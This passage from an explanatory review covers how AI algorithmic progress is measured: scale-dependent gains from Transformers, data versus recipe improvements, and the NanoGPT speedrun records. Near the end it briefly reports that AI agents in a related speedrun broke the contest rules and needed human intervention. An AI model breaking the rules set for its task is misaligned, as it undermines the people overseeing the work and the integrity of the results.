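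The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase, based on fitted exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Within the tested range, the measured gain rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold, fairly close to the 60-fold that Ho and colleagues attribute to switching from LSTMs to Transformers.

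The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, so its line is almost parallel to the modern one, and Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements between them as scale-invariant. But if both exponents held over a long extrapolation, the modern recipe's advantage would nearly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

Extending the lines to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP gives these gains:

- 352-fold from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers
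- 3.7-fold from a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, which also matters more in larger runs
- 2.6-fold from the scale-invariant changes, including the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs

The product is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%.

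This total has changed between versions of the paper. It was 6,930-fold in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, or about a third of the 22,000-fold estimate. In the latest version it is less than a sixth. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining factor of 6.5 could come from better data, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations that they did not study. The share attributed to scale-dependent changes has barely moved. In its summary of the first version, MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where most of the team works, put that share at 91% for the larger budgets of 2025.

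Progress was much slower for anyone training small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have made training only about 20 times more efficient, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over the same period. Companies with large budgets gained far more from the same published ideas.

### Progress without new algorithms

If gains depend on scale, measured algorithmic progress can continue after people stop inventing algorithms. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical example in which the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times as efficient at 2025 budgets. Developers switch to the Transformer in 2018 and then only make their runs larger. Measured against the LSTM, algorithms seem to improve another tenfold by 2025.

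The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which old recipe serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built with the same recipe and trained with budgets that grow about 4-fold a year, the historical rate. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over ordinary Transformers stays at 2-fold, so progress by that measure is zero. Both figures are correct, but a present-day developer can learn what has improved lately only from the comparison with ordinary Transformers. A forecaster who extends the 63% trend will correctly predict how far future models outperform LSTMs, but may learn nothing about how far they outperform current models.

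The measured efficiency gain is much smaller when compute is held constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) takes two figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. With frontier compute growing as it actually did between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only about 155-fold, doubling every 13 months. The curves in the revised paper imply a smaller gain at the frontier but roughly the same gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP.

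Almost all of even the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. On the revised figures, a developer who already had a Transformer in 2017 and never trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained a factor of about 2.6 from the later changes that the paper counts. That excludes better data and tokenizers, but it is far less than doubling every 8 months would have produced.

The distinction matters for rules that limit training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would also ban some algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If most of that fall depended on runs getting larger, progress under a fixed cap would be slower than the historical rate, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

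Scale also affects how easily researchers notice an improvement. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a scale-dependent gain may look modest, or even negative, until someone runs a large test. Forethought argues that such a gain becomes hard to overlook once budgets are large. If researchers had reached 2026 without the Transformer, they would notice even a very poor implementation of it, which might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM instead of 1,000 times.

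### Why separate gains do not multiply

Two changes that separately make training two and three times as efficient may give less than a sixfold gain together. Gundlach and colleagues tested how gains combine with the retro Transformer, which uses four older components. Multiplying the results of the separate ablations predicted that these components would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55. The measured difference between the modern and retro recipes was only a factor of 1.33.

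They attribute this to components being adapted to one another. In their analogy, a Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than in the original, because the parts around it were not designed for it. An ablation similarly puts one old component into a recipe tuned for new ones. The loss in performance includes the effect of this mismatch, so the ablation overstates how much the newer component contributed historically. Swapping all the parts together avoids much of the mismatch.

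The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the two numbers were measured differently. The 1.33 comes from fitted scaling curves, while the 3.55 comes from ablations that used individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that the combined difference is 2.7 when measured from individual runs. By that measure, the product of the separate gains is still too high, but by about 30% instead of a factor of 2.7. The paper's second example, a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over LSTMs that came out as 7.9-fold, is mostly the same shortfall, because the prediction includes the same 3.55.

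The direction of the error still matters for anyone combining reported improvements. Ten changes that each give a 1.2-fold gain would together give about a 6-fold gain if their effects multiplied perfectly, but a company can find the actual gain only by training a model with all ten.

### How far the results can be trusted

The most obvious weakness of the Gundlach study is how far it extrapolates. Its LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, but its conclusions concern budgets about five orders of magnitude larger. Anson Ho calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Hans Gundlach, the first author, told Ho that the team had little compute. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017.

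In the revised paper, Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by widening and narrowing the gap between the two exponents by 25% while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain for 2023 then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, so their estimate of 3,360-fold is uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction, even if both lines stay straight. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case they tried. The team defends its measurements by noting that its Transformer exponent of 0.093 agrees with earlier estimates of 0.092 to 0.106, and that many of the original papers on these innovations used only slightly larger models.

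The LSTM exponent has less support. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, and they accept that a more thorough search for good settings could narrow the gap with Transformers. Developers spent years learning to scale Transformers well, and nobody made a comparable effort for LSTMs. A 2021 study of speech models provides some independent evidence that the exponents differ, since it also found that Transformers scaled better than LSTMs. But other studies have found that changing the architecture hardly alters the exponent.

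A modernized LSTM called xLSTM gives a very different result. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with ordinary Transformers in 672 training runs, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, and xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget. These runs reach the budgets to which Gundlach and colleagues could only extrapolate. xLSTM needs less compute than a Transformer to process long passages, so a developer can train a larger model with the same compute.

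This result is consistent with the historical estimate, because Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out xLSTM and other later variants to represent practice before the Transformer. But reading text in sequence cannot be the cause of a gap of several hundred-fold, since a network that does so can outperform a Transformer. The gap is specific to an old recipe, which trained a one-layer network by tracing errors back through only 32 tokens. Beck and colleagues used a design that trains in parallel and borrows much of its layout from the Transformer. They also used passages of 8,192 tokens, on which attention takes a lot of compute, while Gundlach and colleagues used passages of 128.

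Critics have also questioned the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought cites two papers on how these models scale. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. A reader commenting on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the study, explains why other comparisons might find smaller gains. A mixture-of-experts model needs more training text for each parameter it uses than an ordinary Transformer does, so researchers who give both the same amount put the mixture-of-experts model at a disadvantage. From experiments that adjusted for this, the reader infers a 3-fold gain when the model uses one-eighth of its parameters at a time and a 6-fold gain when it uses one thirty-second.

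Replacing the factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360-fold to almost 12,000-fold, within a factor of two of Ho and colleagues' estimate. It would also make scale dependence more important, because the largest gain that the paper treats as scale-invariant would then depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues reply that most comparisons they found support a factor of 2 or less, and that better ways of choosing the number of experts appeared only after their study period ended in 2023. Their reply is fair for the historical total, but how much mixture-of-experts designs contribute today remains uncertain.

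Other omissions are harder to quantify. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points to methods that let models handle long passages without running out of memory, and asks how the study could explain nearly all of the historical gain without them. This objection is weaker now that the revised study leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. The study also excludes post-training. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably benefits from scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before a developer can reward its successes, but concedes that nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute.

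Scale dependence also cannot explain progress made while training runs stay about the same size. In the post for Epoch AI, Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely cause, though he adds that better data might itself make the scaling curve steeper.

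## How much of the gain comes from better data

Better training data reduces the compute needed to reach a given score, so it produces a compute-equivalent gain just as a better optimizer does. Researchers disagree about whether to call this algorithmic progress. OpenAI's 2020 estimate left data out. Anson Ho includes it in his post for Epoch AI and prefers the term "software progress" because most of the gain may have come from data.

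*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares two families of open models, Qwen3 and the older Llama 2. Their architectures and training setups are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks that benchmarks test. Millidge bases this argument on experience in the field and gives no measurements, but proposes getting some by training a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on both 2022 data and 2025 data, with the same compute each time.

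### Crossing recipes with data

Two researchers published a larger experiment of this kind online in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public collection of text. The recipes start with GPT-2 and end with OLMo-2. The first collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, comes from a far larger web scrape, filtered by a classifier trained to recognize text that improves models.

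The researchers trained models on combinations of these recipes and collections, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. All the models used the same tokenizer and read passages of the same length. At each budget, they varied the size of the model to find the best balance between parameters and text. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. To calculate each gain, they took the score that the 2019 recipe or collection reached at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the later one reached the same score. The gain is the first budget divided by the second.

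At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The annual rates below come from the researchers, and the doubling times are calculated from those rates.

| What counts as progress | Gain, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| Data only | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.7 years |
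| Both changed together | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.5 years |

An estimate that excludes data would show efficiency doubling half as often as one that includes it. The researchers divide the gain from data, 12.0, by the gain from recipes, 3.7, which makes data 3.2 times as important. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain and recipes for one-third.

The researchers also trained all 49 combinations at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and tested whether each score was roughly the sum of a recipe effect and a data effect. This model explained 88% of the variation, and they concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. However, a good additive fit in points does not guarantee that the compute gains multiply. Independent gains of 12.0 and 3.7 should multiply to about 44, but changing both together gave only about 15 (bottom row of the table). The two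 gains may overlap, or scores may not rise steadily enough with compute for adding points to correspond to multiplying compute.

### Why the experiment used benchmarks

Pretraining loss is a smoother measure than a benchmark score, but it does not compare training data fairly. If each model predicts text from its own collection, the model with the easiest text gets the lowest loss, however little it has learned. Testing every model on the same text removes that problem but favors whichever collection most resembles the test.

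Which of two training datasets looks better can depend on the text used to measure loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama by how well they answered questions at a given loss. RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on web pages, and C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

Comparisons between recipes are much less vulnerable to this. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved models to study how loss on one text relates to loss on other texts and on test questions. Changing the training data shifted that relationship substantially, while replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different design, hardly changed it. So two recipes that reach the same loss on the same data will probably produce models that do about equally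 well on other tasks, but a developer can't assume this when the data differ.

The estimate of about 3-fold a year by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues includes better data only to the extent that the data helped models predict Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank. Training data rich in worked exam questions could raise benchmark scores a great deal but barely affect the estimate.

Benchmarks have two drawbacks of their own, the first of which is noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 saved versions of a 1-billion-parameter model and found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes large differences between 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their random starting values. Small errors in a score become large errors in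 a multiplier. If ten times the compute adds five points, for example, an error of one point changes the estimated gain by a factor of 1.6, about as much as a year of progress in the table above.

The 2026 experiment used at least three random seeds for its scaling curves, but only one for each of the 49 combinations. At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe, although it had done better at the smaller budgets and had a lower loss on educational web text. The researchers suspect that noise explains the lower score. They also expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars, because they could tune few settings apart from the learning rate.

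The other drawback is that the size of a data gain depends on what the benchmark tests. The Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions, patents and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText in the experiment, probably because little of that material helps with everyday multiple-choice questions. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, trained on the best matches, and compared the results with training on unfiltered text. The gain averaged 4.7-fold but ranged from 1.8-fold on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4-fold on easy science questions. On 39 benchmarks the researchers had not targeted, the resulting model scored 44.2, below the 46.3 of a model trained with a standard filter. Part of a measured data gain can therefore be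 a shift in what the model is good at.

### Whether the result holds for larger models

The largest runs in the 2026 experiment used about 50 million times less compute than the biggest current pretraining runs, and the researchers give reasons to expect better data to account for a different share of the gain at the larger scale. Poor text takes up capacity that a small model could have used for better text, while a large model has enough capacity to absorb the poor text and still learn from the good.

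In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) compared a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions of it. They trained models on each version until further passes over the text stopped helping. For a model with 15 million parameters, most of the filtered versions gave better results than the full sample however long training lasted. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample eventually gave the best results. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order.

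The crossover is far away for a full-sized collection. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl archive would beat a standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining budget they cite. Until then filtering should help, though the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. In the study that matched documents to benchmarks, keeping the top 3% of the text worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, and keeping the top 30% worked best at 10²³.

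How strictly a developer should filter data also depends on how often they would have to repeat what is left. *Introspective X Training* (2026) found that training only on the highest-quality tier began to hurt beyond about 10²¹ FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that a larger, slightly worse set beat repeated passes over the best 1%. By contrast, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that for German, several passes over a small, carefully filtered set beat one pass over a larger set, and the model was still improving after seven passes. The results are compatible because the German models had not yet reached the point where repetition stops helping.

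There is some evidence of large data gains at higher compute budgets. In *ÜberWeb* (2026), the data company DatologyAI reports that models of 3 and 8 billion parameters trained on its multilingual collection matched strong public models with 4 to 10 times less compute. Those runs used roughly 2,000 to 5,000 times as much compute as the largest in the 2026 experiment. DatologyAI sells data curation. It also compared its models with other companies' models, so some of the gain may come from differences in training recipes rather than data.

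The experiment probably understates the value of recipes as well. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the comparison leaves out the switch to Transformers, which accounts for most of the historical gain in the work of Gundlach and colleagues. It also leaves out the value of methods that make a large run possible. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), a post on Millidge's blog, argues that making such runs possible is the main purpose of architecture research. One example is QK norm, which limits the size of the numbers that go into attention. It barely changes the loss of a small model, but training a large model without it can become unstable. Another example is the mixture-of-experts design. The largest models of this kind have about 10 trillion parameters, compared with hundreds of billions for the largest dense models. A compute multiplier measured at 10¹⁹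 FLOP captures almost none of the value of a method that keeps a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from failing.

### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

Steven Byrnes reached a similar division by reasoning from published results. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts progress into five kinds:

- Changes to the learning algorithm: the Transformer, and then perhaps another 10-fold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.
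- Methods that let models handle long passages, which Byrnes considers important but cannot quantify.
- Optimizations for particular hardware, which can save a lot at first but have a ceiling, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.
- Better data, including text written by paid experts, synthetic data (text generated by AI models) and distillation.
- Changes that efficiency does not describe well, such as training models to reason at length or to handle images.

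As a check, Byrnes used nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), the learning algorithm (5-fold), optimizations (2.5-fold) and data (8-fold). These factors are guesses that multiply to the known total, so they show only that such a split is possible. The 2026 experiment, which also started from GPT-2, later measured 3.7-fold for recipes and 12-fold for data, not far from the guesses of 5 and 8.

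One reader replied that published results contradict this account. On optimizations, they pointed out that large training runs have used between 30% and 55% of their chips' theoretical speed since 2019, so engineers have mostly been offsetting the difficulties of larger clusters. Byrnes accepted this and revised the post. The correction also suggests how Dario Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year could be too high. When a company buys more chips, utilization might drop from 60% to 40% before engineers restore it. Counting that repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain on top of the new chips would count the same compute twice.

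The reader listed over a dozen algorithmic techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and credited one of them, the Muon optimizer, with a gain of about 2-fold. The reader also gave an example of a large efficiency gain without distillation or synthetic data. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, used about a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a passage.

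The example shows that such multipliers exist. But Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books as the data behind the other two families, as well as a very large archive of news. The reader had found no obvious algorithmic cause in the Gopher paper. Since the older models were more efficient, the comparison measures a difference between developers, and better data could explain that difference at least as well as better algorithms.

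Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the roughly 3-fold annual fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality. Another reader objected that distillation should give a single jump, since once every small model learns from a large one, small models improve only as fast as their teachers. Byrnes replied that better teachers are enough to keep the cost falling, because they let developers reach last year's quality with a smaller student. The two positions are compatible if distillation passes on progress that began in the teacher. Synthetic data creates the same accounting problem as DistilBERT did, because researchers can easily leave out the compute that generated the text. Such data is already common in public collections. Of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, 1.9 trillion are web text rephrased by models.

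Much of this dispute is about whether to call a gain algorithmic or credit it to data. AlphaGo Zero learned from games it played against itself, which one reader calls purely algorithmic progress because a better algorithm produced the data. Another notes that programs, not people, filtered the text in modern collections. The choice of label doesn't affect any measurement, as long as each estimate comes with a statement of what it covers. The factual questions are how much recipes and data each contribute at frontier budgets, and how much synthetic data adds. The 2026 experiment did not test synthetic data. Most of its collections are selections from the same Common Crawl archive, and there is a limit to how far developers can filter it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines whether such limits would hold back AI systems that do AI research.

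### Why outsiders overlook data gains

When a company releases a model's weights, it has to reveal the architecture, because nobody could run the model otherwise. Researchers can then copy a new component, remove it and measure the difference. But the weights don't include the training data, and developers rarely describe it in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. Outsiders can confirm that Qwen3 and Llama 2 have nearly the same design, but they can't retrain one on the other's data.

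Developers also tend to improve their data and enlarge their training runs at the same time. Millidge points out that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would have been much worse than GPT-4, but no company released one, and probably none trained one. Without that comparison, observers can easily credit scale for gains that came from better data. Spending on data gives a rough indication of how large those gains are. Millidge put the annual revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each in 2025, most of it apparently from large AI developers. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including the simulated tasks they use for reinforcement learning.

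## Many small improvements or a few breakthroughs

Researchers can list the changes between one published recipe and the next, but they still disagree about whether progress comes from many small improvements or a few breakthroughs. This is partly because "breakthrough" can mean a change that saves a lot of compute, one that is highly original, or one that makes further gains possible. Many changes fit only one of these descriptions.

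### Four changes that are hard to classify

The Transformer was original, and many later improvements, such as rotary encoding, FlashAttention and modern mixture-of-experts designs, modify it or speed up part of it. Its compute saving over the LSTM was smaller in small training runs. Forethought cites an early estimate of about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a saving of several hundred-fold at 2023 compute budgets.

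Tuning the learning rate is routine work that leads to no new ideas, but it can shorten training as much as an invention does. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The first improvement combined a tuned learning rate with rotary encoding and cut the time from 45 minutes to 31.4, a factor of 1.43. If rotary encoding contributed a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, as one earlier comparison found, tuning contributed about as much.

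Estimates of the saving from mixture-of-experts designs range from 2-fold to 20-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts it at 2- or 3-fold, because DeepSeek-V3's version includes refinements that the Gundlach study did not cover. DeepSeek took an existing idea further, and that idea now lets developers build models with trillions of parameters.

Muon, an optimizer that first appeared in the speedrun, saves a modest amount but has led to further gains. An optimizer decides how to correct the model's weights after each batch of text. The correction to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, G, which factors into USVᵀ. U and V describe a set of directions, and S holds the strength of the correction in each. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, so that every direction gets a similar strength. Computing the factors exactly would take too long, so Muon scales the matrix until no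 strength exceeds 1 and then applies a polynomial five times, using only matrix multiplications. The effect on each strength s is

s → 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Strengths that start at 1 and 0.1 both end up near 0.7.

Few of the individual parts were new. The iterative method dates from 1933. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse suggested it in 2024 as a way to compute an older optimizer, Shampoo, and Bernstein sent Jordan a draft. Jordan and other contributors found many of the details by experiment in a similar contest for image classifiers.

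The Muon optimizer cut the speedrun record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a factor of 1.26. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the improvement as 1.35, and *Modded-NanoGPT* estimates that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with the usual optimizer. Two later records, which came from improving Muon and spreading its calculations across the chips, together gave another factor of 1.3, about as much as the original gain. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have since adopted Muon.

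### Why a total does not reveal a breakthrough

The three sizes of gain that Amodei describes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) (often about 1.2, sometimes 2, rarely 10) are compatible with either view of progress. If gains multiply, thirteen small ones give

1.2¹³ ≈ 10.7

which is slightly more than one of the rare tenfold discoveries. A company whose recipe has become ten times as efficient may have made one breakthrough or none. Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year would take about eight gains of 1.2, two gains of 2, or one tenfold gain every 20 months.

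In practice gains overlap, so a company would need more small ones to reach a factor of ten. It would need 16 to 19 if they overlapped as much as the components that Gundlach and colleagues combined. Amodei doesn't say how often each size of gain occurs, so we can't tell from his description which size contributes most. If a company found thirty small gains for every tenfold one, and the small ones multiplied without overlapping, together they would improve efficiency by a factor of 237.

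The reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how easily people can mistake a large total gain for a breakthrough. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after the company released its reasoning model R1. Amodei argued that the real innovation was in the earlier V3, and that even V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". If costs fall 4-fold a year, matching a year-old American model should cost a quarter as much. Amodei judged V3 to be about a factor of 2 behind those models, so a cost 8 times lower would still have been on trend. His arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on his own guess about the trend, and as the head of a competitor he had an interest in calling V3 ordinary.

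Amodei puts changes in what developers scale up in a separate category. His example is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which companies had only begun to scale up. Raising spending on it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A compute multiplier measured early would miss most of the value of such a change, because most of the gains come later.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun is the best public record of how gains accumulate. Contestants race to train a model on eight Nvidia H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text. Andrej Karpathy's replication of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, had reached that loss in 45 minutes. Contestants may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the code, but not the stream of training text. Because loss varies from run to run, contestants must submit enough runs to show, at a significance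 level of 0.01, that the average loss is no higher than 3.28.

These rules avoid two problems with the historical estimates. Better data cannot contribute to the gains, and nobody needs a scaling law to convert a drop in loss into compute. But the contest measures time, so the records mix changes that reduce the number of operations with engineering that gets more operations per second from the chips. One record, which cut the training time from 13.1 minutes to 12.0, came from installing a new version of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training.

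By early 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold, to 3 minutes, and the number of training tokens had fallen almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Since the models were all about the same size, nearly all the speedup came from using fewer operations. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reaches the same conclusion for the contest up to 2026 and finds that engineering contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

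That number is a net effect. Upgrading PyTorch, spreading out Muon's calculations and switching to shorter numbers gave a combined factor of 1.33, so other changes must have slowed the chips down while letting the model learn more from each token. The starting code was also already efficient. Gundlach estimates that better use of the hardware made training GPT-2 about 2.25 times cheaper from 2019 to 2024, though some of the inputs to that estimate could be wrong by a factor of four.

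Five of the first twenty improvements exceeded a factor of 1.2:

| Record | Main changes | Minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 to 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 3 | Muon | 31.4 to 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 5 | New activation function, QK norm, different starting weights | 22.3 to 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, limits on output values | 10.8 to 8.2 | 1.32 |
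| 12 | FlexAttention, a faster way to run attention on long passages | 7.2 to 5.03 | 1.43 |

These five records multiply to a factor of 5, and the other fifteen to a factor of about 3. The next 56 records, up to March 2026, multiply to a factor of only 2.1, or about 1.3% each. The contest therefore went from a few sizable steps to many tiny ones, most of them far below the smallest size Amodei describes.

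Progress was also uneven over time. The record time fell 8-fold between October 2024 and mid-January 2025, then stayed near 3 minutes until July. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes the renewed progress that followed, and by March 2026 the record was 1.43 minutes. These changes of pace are hard to interpret without knowing how many hours people worked. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds no clear change in the speedrun's slope around the start of 2026, when the effects of AI-assisted research might have become visible. It also notes that unacknowledged use of AI may have contributed to the faster progress since late 2025.

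### Depth and origin of the ideas

In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a classification of all 77 records, which came from 36 contributors. METR (2026) used an AI coding assistant to review the code changes and rate each record by depth and origin. The depth ratings were "shallow" (adjusting a setting or adopting a library), "moderate", "deep" and "breakthrough" (a new research contribution that others widely adopted). METR gave Muon as an example of a breakthrough. The origin ratings recorded whether contributors had imported the idea, adapted it or invented it during the contest.

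Shallow and moderate records together gave about 21-fold of the 31-fold total, or 89% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Since the factors multiply, everything deeper gave only about 1.5-fold.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Imported | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented | 1.6 | 14% |

Original ideas became more common as ideas that were easy to borrow ran out. Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention, Muon, compared with a third of the later records. But the later inventions produced small gains. Muon accounts for about half of the inventions' combined 1.6-fold gain on a logarithmic scale, and the roughly 19 others together account for a factor of less than 1.3.

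Deep ideas may still matter a lot, because METR rated what each contributor added to the contest, and a contributor can import a deep idea with a few lines of code. FlexAttention is sophisticated software, for example, but the record that used it mainly required switching to it. The first 20 records largely caught up with research from the previous several years, so the 89% reflects how easily people can adopt known ideas and is little evidence of how hard those ideas were to find.

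Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a human. Teams had built these agents for research or optimization, and the agents improved how work was distributed across chips, memory use and the learning-rate schedule. One agent, Station, found that the training code had been ignoring a setting, a problem human contributors had missed for months. METR rated all four records shallow or moderate, and none as an invention. It doesn't consider this strong evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people, because there are only four such records and they look much like recent human ones.

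It is also unclear how much humans directed this work. When Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran two agents on a related speedrun for optimizers, its staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but also when agents broke the rules or fixated on one method. METR had counted five AI-credited records in the main contest by August 2026. In June, Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive had cut the time by 3%, from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

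METR gives four reasons for caution about this evidence:

- AI models may have read the relevant ideas in public code or papers. Starting an agent from the latest record deals with copied code, but not with ideas it has absorbed from the literature.
- The records show only what worked, so nobody can count the failed attempts by people or agents.
- Training a model with 124 million parameters may have little in common with training one with more than 100 billion.
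- Pretraining is one part of AI research, and it is unclear how a speedup there would combine with progress in the other parts.

Some evidence suggests that much of the gain carries over to larger models. Jordan enlarged the October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version, a factor of 2.5. At the original size, the recipe was then about 3.5 times as fast as the baseline, though the two factors are only roughly comparable because the targets differ. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), also says that many recent improvements to nanochat originated in the speedrun. Jordan accepts that some tricks, such as limiting the size of the model's output values, probably won't work at large scale.

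### Which reading fits the history

The main evidence for a few breakthroughs is Gundlach and colleagues' finding that two changes account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct. Josephson goes further and attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain to advances that need large amounts of compute. That share seems too high on a logarithmic scale. Josephson's team estimated that the Transformer gave up to a 50-fold gain, and measured a 3.5-fold gain from small improvements. If these were the total gains from each kind of advance, the small improvements would account for about a quarter of the progress.

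Ho and colleagues attribute less of the progress to the same two changes. They estimate that the Transformer was worth almost two years of ordinary progress, and that the 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data was worth 8 to 16 months. Together, the two changes account for about a third of the progress between 2014 and 2023. Even using a higher estimate of 60-fold from the same research, the Transformer would account for only about 40% of the total. The two studies differ mainly over whether the Transformer's advantage kept growing with scale.

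Gundlach takes the speedrun as support for the breakthrough view. Small models became only about 1.6 times more efficient each year between 2019 and 2026, and none of the changes made in the contest seems to depend strongly on scale. If small improvements add up this slowly, a few changes that matter more in large runs must explain the faster progress at the frontier. But the speedrun suggests that the earlier study missed some small improvements. The study's list of innovations predicts a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, while the speedrun's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that part of the gap comes from tricks that work only at one size, and part from innovations that the study left out.

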